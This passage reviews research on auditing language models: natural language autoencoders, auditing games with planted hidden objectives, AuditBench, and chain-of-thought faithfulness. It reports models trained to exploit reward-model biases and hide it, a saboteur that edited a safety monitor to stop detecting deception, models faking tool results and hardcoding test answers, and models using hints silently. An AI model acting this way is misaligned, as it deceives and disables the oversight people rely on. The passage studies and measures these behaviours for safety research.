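Anthropic's team found that confabulation stayed flat during training, but Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that it rose. They retrained NLAs for three open models and tracked a combined measure of unsupported claims and bad writing. Its correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. The studies used different models and definitions of confabulation, so both findings could be correct.

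Lek and colleagues also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model judged that the source text contradicted or failed to support 76 to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. Unsupported claims are not necessarily false, but some were clearly invented. For example, one text about the singer Jonn Hart gives his real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. In a rerun, a description of that text correctly included the theme of a person's real name, but gave the names "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead.

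Yet the descriptions were informative enough that a language model given only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time. A false name can still help the reconstructor if it suggests roughly the right kind of text, and the reward does not depend on whether the name is correct.

True information can also fail to increase the reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. Without a description, every direction is an equally good guess. If the reconstructor guesses east, its squared error is 0 for east, 2 for north or south, and 4 for west, which averages 2. If the verbaliser correctly writes "east or west", the error from guessing east is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, so the average is still 2 even though the description has ruled out half the possibilities.

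Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, "east or west" is enough to settle the direction, so the verbaliser earns a reward for writing it. This reduced the share of claims that the source text contradicted or did not support:

| Model | Anthropic's release | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
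|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The Flow-NLA descriptions were about as useful for answering questions about the text, but most of their claims still lacked support.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) rewarded an NLA directly for accurate descriptions. Mossing also worked on the original NLA paper. After 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, the researchers trained the NLA for 50 more rounds in which Claude checked its descriptions against the text and some likely continuations. Specific true claims increased the reward, and false ones reduced it. The NLA's claims about the text became substantially more accurate, with little harm to most of its other abilities.

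Using a similar reward throughout training taught the NLA to be vague instead. It described one list of music genres as a "music listing involving release or artist context". Even the brief version did not directly improve claims about the model's inner state, because Claude could not check them and was told to ignore them.

### When longer training hurts

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs reveal information useful in an audit. In one test, Qwen3-8B guessed facts about the writers of various texts, such as their age group or native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself. The researchers knew the right answers, so this is better evidence than a high FVE that the descriptions contain true information. The model also could not reliably report this information when asked.

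In another test, researchers gave Qwen clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken. They kept the cases in which Qwen made up a result and did not admit it. Some of the NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations in these cases contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggested that Qwen represented the result as fake. Only about 1% of descriptions included such signs when Qwen had not made anything up. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs.

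All the tracked abilities improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, some kept improving, while others stopped improving or got worse, even though reconstruction was still getting better. For example, descriptions became less useful for working out when a book was written. The reward may have favoured details that helped the reconstructor over ones that would help an auditor.

An NLA can also get a high reward by copying the text, since the reconstructor can work out much of the activation from a quotation. Bazzani and Mossing trained one version that read activations from 12 neighbouring positions. Its longest quotations averaged 11.2 word fragments, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. The longer quotations did not seem to make it less useful overall, but an auditor could already read the quoted words in the transcript.

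They also tested whether NLAs could detect when a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and neither longer training nor their improved methods helped much. One possible reason is that a single activation contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a study in which NLAs did not help predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Denamganaï's probe did find some information about hints, but in other models and on a different task.

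### Unspoken mathematical reasoning

Language models can solve some mathematical problems without writing out any steps. If an NLA could describe those hidden steps, people could monitor reasoning that never appears in the model's answer. Hu and Greenblatt (2026) tested this with NLAs for open models and found that the NLAs might sometimes reveal such reasoning, but not reliably.

Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on 4,913 problems. Qwen had to answer immediately, and the NLA described the activation just before the answer. Claude then judged whether any of five descriptions mentioned a plausible way to solve the problem, such as a particular algebraic formula. Scores rose early in training and later fell, as they did for dating books. Even a description that passed might name a method Qwen didn't use, because Claude judged only whether the method suited the problem and Qwen's answer.

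## Searching for planted hidden objectives

Nobody knows which methods Qwen really used on those problems, and audits of language models have the same difficulty. If investigators find no hidden objectives in a model, it may have none, or they may have missed one. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* describes this as one of the two major challenges for audits, along with the researcher time they take.

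In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and investigators who don't know the objective try to find it. Because the first group knows the objective, it can check whether the investigators succeeded. Researchers had earlier tested heat maps in much the same way, by training image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag. If the model is a language model, the first group can also train it to give false answers about itself.

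### A model trained to exploit its graders

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic. The hidden objective concerned reward models, networks that predict how highly people would rate an answer. Developers use these predictions as scores when they train a language model. Reward models make mistakes, so a language model can learn to earn high scores with answers that people wouldn't prefer.

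The researchers planted the objective in three stages:

1. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring recipes with chocolate and marking down advice to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to act on 47 of these biases when it answered users.
3. They trained it to keep the objective secret, even under hostile questioning.

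This is the model that recommended chocolate for soup in the experiment by Lindsey and colleagues.

The five biases left out of the second stage test what the model learned. A model that had learned only 47 habits should not act on them. If it does, having encountered them only in text that describes reward models giving them high scores, it has probably learned something more general about pursuing high scores. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The resulting model acted more often on both the trained and the held-out biases.

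In the replication, the third stage of training also changed how the model explained its own behaviour. In an answer about photosynthesis, the model gave an efficiency of 3.5% and added that this was odds of roughly 1 to 28. A user asked why it had included the odds. Before the third stage, the model gave a roughly correct explanation, blaming biases in reward models and citing the Oxford study. Afterwards, it gave a plausible but false one, that odds are simply a helpful way to express probabilities. It still acted on the biases about as often as before.

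### How the human teams found it

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and that three of them found it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the teams' methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Success depended heavily on having samples of that data, and the team without them failed.

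The data was so useful because it contained documents describing the biases. A team that found the Oxford study had much of the answer in writing. Interpretability tools may have helped for the same reason. The SAE in the original game had been trained on those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point to later work in which AI agents won with such an SAE but failed with one that had never processed the documents. They worry that SAEs may have worked here mainly as a complicated way of searching for text that revealed the biases.

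A developer auditing its own model can search the training data, so this is a legitimate way to find a planted objective. But the data may contain no document describing a fault that arose naturally, and outside auditors may not have access to the data.

Some tricks required only sending the model text. The model had been trained to conceal its objective in its replies as an assistant, so the researchers had it write the user's next message or continue a passage about an assistant behaving strangely. Writing the user's message revealed something about reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and continuing the passage did so in 11.4%. At the higher rate, 20 samples have a 91% chance of including at least one leak. Neither trick worked on the replication after concealment training. An audit method can therefore work well on one model and fail on another with essentially the same objective.

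### Automated investigators

People can play the same game only once, because afterward they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to investigate instead. A single agent won the Marks game 13% of the time, often failing because it stuck to an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

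Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar agent to test NLAs. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text without the Oxford documents. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use different combinations of tools. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew of its odd behaviours as documented reward-model biases, not just list the behaviours.

According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA across the answer, and found a description that mentioned something like "known reward model biases". The SAE did not reliably help in any setting. It had components for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in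 general.

NLAs helped the agents connect a quirk they had already noticed to the objective behind it, but did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks they found. This makes NLAs valuable for the process claim, since they help explain a known quirk, but less useful for the absence claim, which requires finding quirks that nobody has noticed.

The result also depended on which layer the NLA read. At the usual layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, NLA explanations mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The team chose a layer just before the midpoint because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a component for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have such a finding to guide the choice of layer.

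Agents that could search only the early training texts won more often than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with all the data assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there. NLAs improved their win rate but did not help the agents with only the early texts, which found the Oxford documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

### Fourteen behaviours instead of one

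All these results concern one objective. AuditBench covers 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

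The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which made 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools. These were some of its average success rates:

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Prompts that make the model write the user's turn, by a helper model | 53.2% |
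| Opening words for the model's answers, by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without looking inside the model. Tools that did look inside raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training. On models with the stronger concealment training, they made the agent slightly worse.

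One reason is that a tool can produce false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases, the agent failed to use good evidence from the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. An SAE found components related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that how developers set up a tool for the agent matters as much as the tool itself. They say this may change as agents become more capable; investigators much stronger than Haiku 4.5 already exist.

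The scoring was generous. The agent made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any one of them was right, even if the other nine were wrong. The agent was also told that there was a behaviour to find, so it had no reason to conclude that a model had none.

### How the planting affects the search

Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models in AuditBench and 22.2% on the hardest. Both groups had the same behaviours, so an audit's success depends heavily on how a behaviour got into the model.

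The groups did not all show their behaviours equally strongly, which could explain part of the difference. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They trained 61 models of about a billion parameters, each to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

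Detection still varied widely. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The team then trained new models to imitate the original models' answers. The imitators showed the quirk about as often as the original models, but the investigator identified it only 16.3% of the time. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual training texts are stylistically odd and leave a trace that has little to do with the quirk. The imitators learned from more natural answers, so they may not have picked up this trace.

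Another method mixed the quirk into one stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. The investigator identified these quirks 10.8% of the time. The strongest results also generally required comparing a model with a version from before the quirk was added, which may not exist for a natural fault. The models were small and the quirks trivial, so the exact rates may not carry over to leading models. But the results are good evidence that success on one kind of planted behaviour is a poor predictor of success on another.

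Planting can also make a behaviour harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, re-examined 19 of the models with quirks. ("Model organism" is the field's term for a model with a planted behaviour.) They used the logit lens, which converts an activation into the words it would favour if it came from the last layer. The lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Training one model from another set to answer only yes or no had left it unable to give any reason for its decisions. We therefore can't assume that planted behaviours are always easier to find, although the imitation results suggest that many are.

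### Games with innocent models

An auditing game can measure false alarms only if some of its models have no planted objective. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and included two models without that training. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of the models trained to sabotage edited the code so that the monitor no longer looked for deception.

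An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. Coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model.

The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they got lost when it summarised them along with thousands of others, many of which contained unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

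This test was fairly easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. It was also small, with only three saboteurs and two innocent models. An audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly accused 78% of innocent models would still clear both about 5% of the time.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds 75% of them and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective and the audit misses 25. It also clears the 900 innocent models, so the chance that a cleared model has a hidden objective is

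25 / (25 + 900) ≈ 2.7%

That is a substantial improvement on 10%. The 75% matches the three human teams out of four, but four teams are a tiny sample. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. Other rates from these games give weaker results:

| Detection rate | Source of the rate | Chance of a hidden objective after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
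| 75% | Human teams in the Marks game | 2.7% |
| 51.3% | AuditBench, easiest group | 5.1% |
| 42% | Anthropic's agents with pooled findings | 6.1% |
| 22.2% | AuditBench, hardest group | 8.0% |
| 13% | A single Anthropic agent | 8.8% |

A serious audit would use more people, more time and better agents than most of these experiments, so the lower rates probably understate how often it would find a planted objective, though they could still overstate how often it would find a natural one. Activation oracles succeeded about 2.5 times as often on the original models as on the imitators. If natural objectives were harder to find by the same factor, the 75% rate would fall to 30%, and an audit that found nothing would still leave a 7.2% chance of a hidden objective.

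False alarms make both clean results and positive ones less informative. If the audit also flagged half of all models without hidden objectives, a clean result would leave a 5.3% chance of a hidden objective instead of 2.7%, and a positive result would raise the chance from 10% to only about 14%. The Marks game and AuditBench included no models without hidden objectives, so their results can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate.

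A second audit helps less if it uses the same methods as the first, because it will tend to miss the same things. If two independent audits that each find 75% of hidden objectives both found nothing, the chance that the system has one would fall to 0.7%. It would fall less if the audits shared blind spots. In the Marks game, a second team without the training data might well have failed for the same reason as the first.

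Nobody knows the detection rate for natural hidden objectives. It may be lower than the rate for planted ones, since *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that tools that had helped in auditing games did not help an agent predict behaviour that nobody had planted. Researchers can measure detection only for natural faults that someone has already discovered, such as Claude's unexpected replies in Russian, and those may be the easiest to find.

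## Whether explanations predict behaviour in new cases

Auditing games test investigators only on behaviour that someone already knows about, but researchers can also test explanations of natural behaviour whose true cause nobody knows. If an explanation gives the real reasons for an answer, it should help people predict what the model will do when the input changes. Suppose a model turns down a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is too low. Anyone who believes this should expect a different answer if the income doubles, and the same answer if only the applicant's street address changes. They can then make each change separately and check the model's answers.

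Researchers use the term "counterfactual simulatability" for how well an explanation helps predict a model's behaviour in new cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a common way to measure it. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and a changed question, and guesses how the model will answer the changed one. The predictor then guesses again after reading the explanation. The explanation counts as useful if the second guesses are more accurate.

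### Hints that explanations leave out

The simplest version of the test uses a planted hint, such as the professor's supposed opinion in Denamganaï's test of NLAs. If the hint changed the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention it would wrongly lead a reader to expect the same answer without the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early and influential experiment of this kind, which Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 answered multiple-choice questions after seeing some examples. In one version, the right answer to every example was in the same position, such as B. The models often chose that position for the new question too, and such biases reduced their accuracy by up to 36%. Their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, never mentioned the pattern and instead gave plausible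 arguments for whichever answer the model chose.

Later models write much longer reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of them with six kinds of hint, including an expert's supposed opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so greater length is no sign that a model has disclosed it. When reinforcement learning led models to use hints more often to earn rewards, they mentioned using them less than 2% of the time.

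The rate depends heavily on the model. Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open models and found that they acknowledged the hint's influence between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate also depends on how acknowledgements are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But a keyword can appear in reasoning that never admits the hint mattered, and final answers may contain fewer keywords because they are shorter. Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

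More recent models still follow hints without mentioning them. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It measured how often each model followed a simple hint without mentioning it, and subtracted how often the model chose the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for GPT-5.5. With only 60 questions per model, chance could easily explain a difference of 3 points, though not one of 38.

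*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that these tests may confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A network does many calculations in parallel, so any account in ordinary language has to leave things out. This is a fair point about explanations in general, but a reader needs to know that a hint changed the answer in order to predict the answer without it. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem, but still consider the remaining unfaithfulness dangerous. They used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and estimated that 21.7% made central claims that depend on the written reasoning reflecting the model's real computation.

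### When the task requires written reasoning

A model can use a simple hint without writing anything about it. But it can do only a limited amount of calculation before each word fragment it writes, so when a task needs more, it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. The evaluation group METR therefore suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad instead of a story about the model's reasoning.

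METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this with mathematics questions that a model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers, which are hard to guess, so a model that got one right after seeing a clue had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, such as a note that gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002.

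In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex for the model to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is relaxed, because a model that did the clue's arithmetic in full would pass even if it claimed to have seen the numbers in a dream. A stricter standard requires the model to acknowledge the clue, and models did not do this reliably even when the clues were complex. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make models use the clues consistently, and warns that the prompt may have made them mention the clues more often.

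For monitoring, the relaxed standard may be enough. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the question and the chain of thought but not the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. These rates are impressive, but most flags would be false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, o3 would flag about 39 of every 1,000 runs, and about 38 of those flags would be mistakes.

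Dhoot found a similar pattern in newer models. One of the complex hints numbers the letters from A = 0 and gives the correct answer as

(X + D) mod 4

X is 23 and D is 3, and dividing their sum by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C. When given such hints, models chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint at most 5 percentage points more often than they chose that answer with no hint. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), the paper on the same experiments, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 often followed complex hints but almost always mentioned them when it did.

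These results are encouraging, but they don't show whether the other models couldn't use the complex hints silently or were just less likely to. They also depend on the model. Most of the eleven needed written reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not, so more capable models may be able to do more without writing it down. Even when models could work out a hint silently, they left it unmentioned less than 30% of the time. But nobody had told them to hide anything, and Dhoot notes that training models to avoid a monitor's objections could change this.

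Planted hints also make the task easier for researchers, who know what to look for. Karvonen and colleagues give an example without a planted hint, from a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before it answers. Asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, the model chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Popularity may have played some part, but a reader who relied on the stated reason would not have predicted this change.

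### Measuring what an explanation adds

Hint tests check whether an explanation mentions one known cause. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead measured how well explanations help a predictor across many ordinary cases. The study asked 18 language models yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets. Six datasets contained people's records, with questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon resign. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

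Each model answered and explained its answer. The researchers then chose a similar case from the same dataset, usually differing in one or two facts, and asked five other models to predict the first model's answer to it. They used existing records because invented changes can describe patients who could not exist. There were 7,000 pairs of cases.

Some predictions are easy without an explanation, because small changes often leave the answer the same. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers, which they call normalised simulatability gain:

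gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is

(0.78 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) ≈ 27%

So the explanation removed about 27% of their errors. A perfect explanation would score 100%, a useless one 0%, and a misleading one less than 0%. These are some of the results:

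| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |

The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. Very small models did badly, but beyond a modest size, larger models had no clear advantage, and the best score came from a model with 4 billion parameters. In the Qwen models, explanations written for the user helped more than the raw chain of thought, perhaps because the chains were over five times as long and the relevant facts were harder to find. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applied a similar test to both human predictors and language models, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

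### Why the gain is not all self-knowledge

An explanation could help a predictor without revealing anything special about the model that wrote it. Before reading the explanations, the predictors expected the model to change its answer too often. When the model had kept its original answer, four of the five predictors wrongly predicted a change at least 21% of the time, and the worst did so 39% of the time. Explanations roughly halved most of these rates. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making predictors less inclined to predict a change.

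Mayne and colleagues tested this by swapping the explanations. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only slightly:

| Models | Gain from own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
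| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The difference was statistically significant for every family, and Mayne and colleagues take it as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. Models may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so one model's explanation can be a good guide to another's behaviour. An explanation's usefulness for prediction is therefore weak evidence that the model drew on its own reasoning to write it.

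Some explanations were also badly wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that when the numbers are equal it is better not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the new case wrong after reading it. This happened about 6 to 9% of the time for the leading models and up to 15% for the smallest. The label is slightly too strong, because some predictors might also have been wrong without the explanation, and a model that answers inconsistently is hard to predict from any explanation. But inconsistency does not account for most of the errors. In repeated trials of Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question would have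 had a gain of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for predictors that read the model's explanations.

The gain also differed widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes records but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. All the Gemma models had negative gains on the dilemmas, including −30.4% for the 12-billion-parameter version, so a predictor would have done better to ignore their explanations. Mayne and colleagues found no general tendency for explanations to mislead more when race or sex changed. This is reassuring for medical records, but the poor results on moral dilemmas are a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a model's values from its explanations.

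### Finding out why models behave oddly

Medical records have a limited number of facts, so it is clear what could have mattered. In an ordinary conversation, almost any phrase could be the cause. Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to find and explain natural behaviour of this kind:

1. A model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it.
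3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways to find the cause. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge checks how well the results support the explanation.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B about a program with a function called randomNum(max, min), which computed

floor(random × max) + min

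where random is at least 0 and less than 1. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", without changing the calculation, and the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

Other edits made the explanation more precise. Gemma still made errors about 57% of the time when the names were "upper" and "lower", but only about 10% of the time when they were "multiplier" and "offset". Removing the rest of the program made no real difference. Even adding a comment that correctly explained the calculation left the error rate at about 73%. Gemma seems to have relied on what the names normally mean, even though it often worked through the individual steps correctly.

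Each investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the investigator. The written explanations may still be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues scored their tests only on the measured effects of the edits.

### Tools that did not improve predictions

The researchers next tested whether tools for reading activations help predict those effects. A predictor saw a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The team used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so that the right answers were clear. The predictor could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE, but could not run the edited prompt.

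None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 predictions about Gemma (0.5 would be guessing):

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

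The result was the same for Qwen3-8B and when predictors could use the tools more often. The team also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

The tools usually described the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour it caused, but not the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only three (0.6%). Weaker clues appeared for 47% of these edits, but also for 30% of the edits that made little difference. These clues added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation.

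Some descriptions misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But the NLA's descriptions suggested that Gemma was thinking of examples of famous streamers, and xQc is one. After reading them, the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

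Tools of the same kind had helped investigators find planted objectives, probably because planting an objective leaves unusual concepts in the activations that the prompt doesn't explain. In natural cases, the cause of the behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so it doesn't stand out.

Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs add as a source of hypotheses. They described four behaviours that NLAs had helped to explain, including the Russian replies to English messages, and asked older Claude models to suggest causes. For each behaviour, the right cause was among the first three suggestions at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the answers, which may have helped the models a little. Still, an auditor could easily ask a model for such a list before using an NLA.

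### Training models to predict themselves

CHIVE's experiments also provide training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations and asked whether a particular edit would change its behaviour, then trained it on the answers measured in the experiments. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and about 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

Both models became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, and their AUCs came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's when it read the same conversations. The skill also carried over to planted hints, which were not in the training data. In one test, a user gave an opinion about a moral dispute, and Qwen3-8B had to predict whether it would have answered differently without that opinion. Before training, it answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and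 9% of the cases where it hadn't. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, detecting only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

These gains don't seem to come from introspection. The team trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of the same size on identical data about Qwen, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The same was true with the roles reversed. The models had apparently learned facts about a model's behaviour that a different model could learn too. This seems to conflict with the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also cite other researchers who found self-knowledge in the hint setting using the same two models, so the question is still open.

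Training models to explain themselves in their own words was less successful. The new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they often named specific edits that would not change the behaviour. Good results on hints can also fail to carry over to ordinary questions. In a study by Hase and Potts, one training method produced a gain of 35 percentage points on hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions.

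### Reconciling the two studies

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations help, and Karvonen and colleagues found that they don't. Much of the apparent conflict comes from what they tested:

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The model's own account | Mainly readings of activations, with a separate test of the model's own account |
| Behaviour | Yes-or-no answers, mostly about short records | Odd behaviour in open-ended conversations |
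| Change | Usually one or two facts in a record | A deliberate edit to the prompt |
| Predictor's information without the explanation | The case and the answer | The conversation, including the model's full response |

The two main results could both be right, whatever the task, because they concern different kinds of explanation. A model's own account can name the fact that mattered, while an NLA mostly describes what an activation contains at one point in the text.

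But the separate test of self-explanations appears to conflict with the earlier result. Mayne and colleagues found a gain of 29% for Qwen3-8B, while Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from its untrained explanations. Karvonen and colleagues switched off the model's written reasoning, which Mayne and colleagues may not have done, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. With a short medical record, a predictor can use a sentence about cholesterol to work out which of a few facts to watch. Karvonen and colleagues deliberately selected surprising behaviour, and a model that misreads a function because of its parameter names is unlikely to be able to identify those names as the reason.

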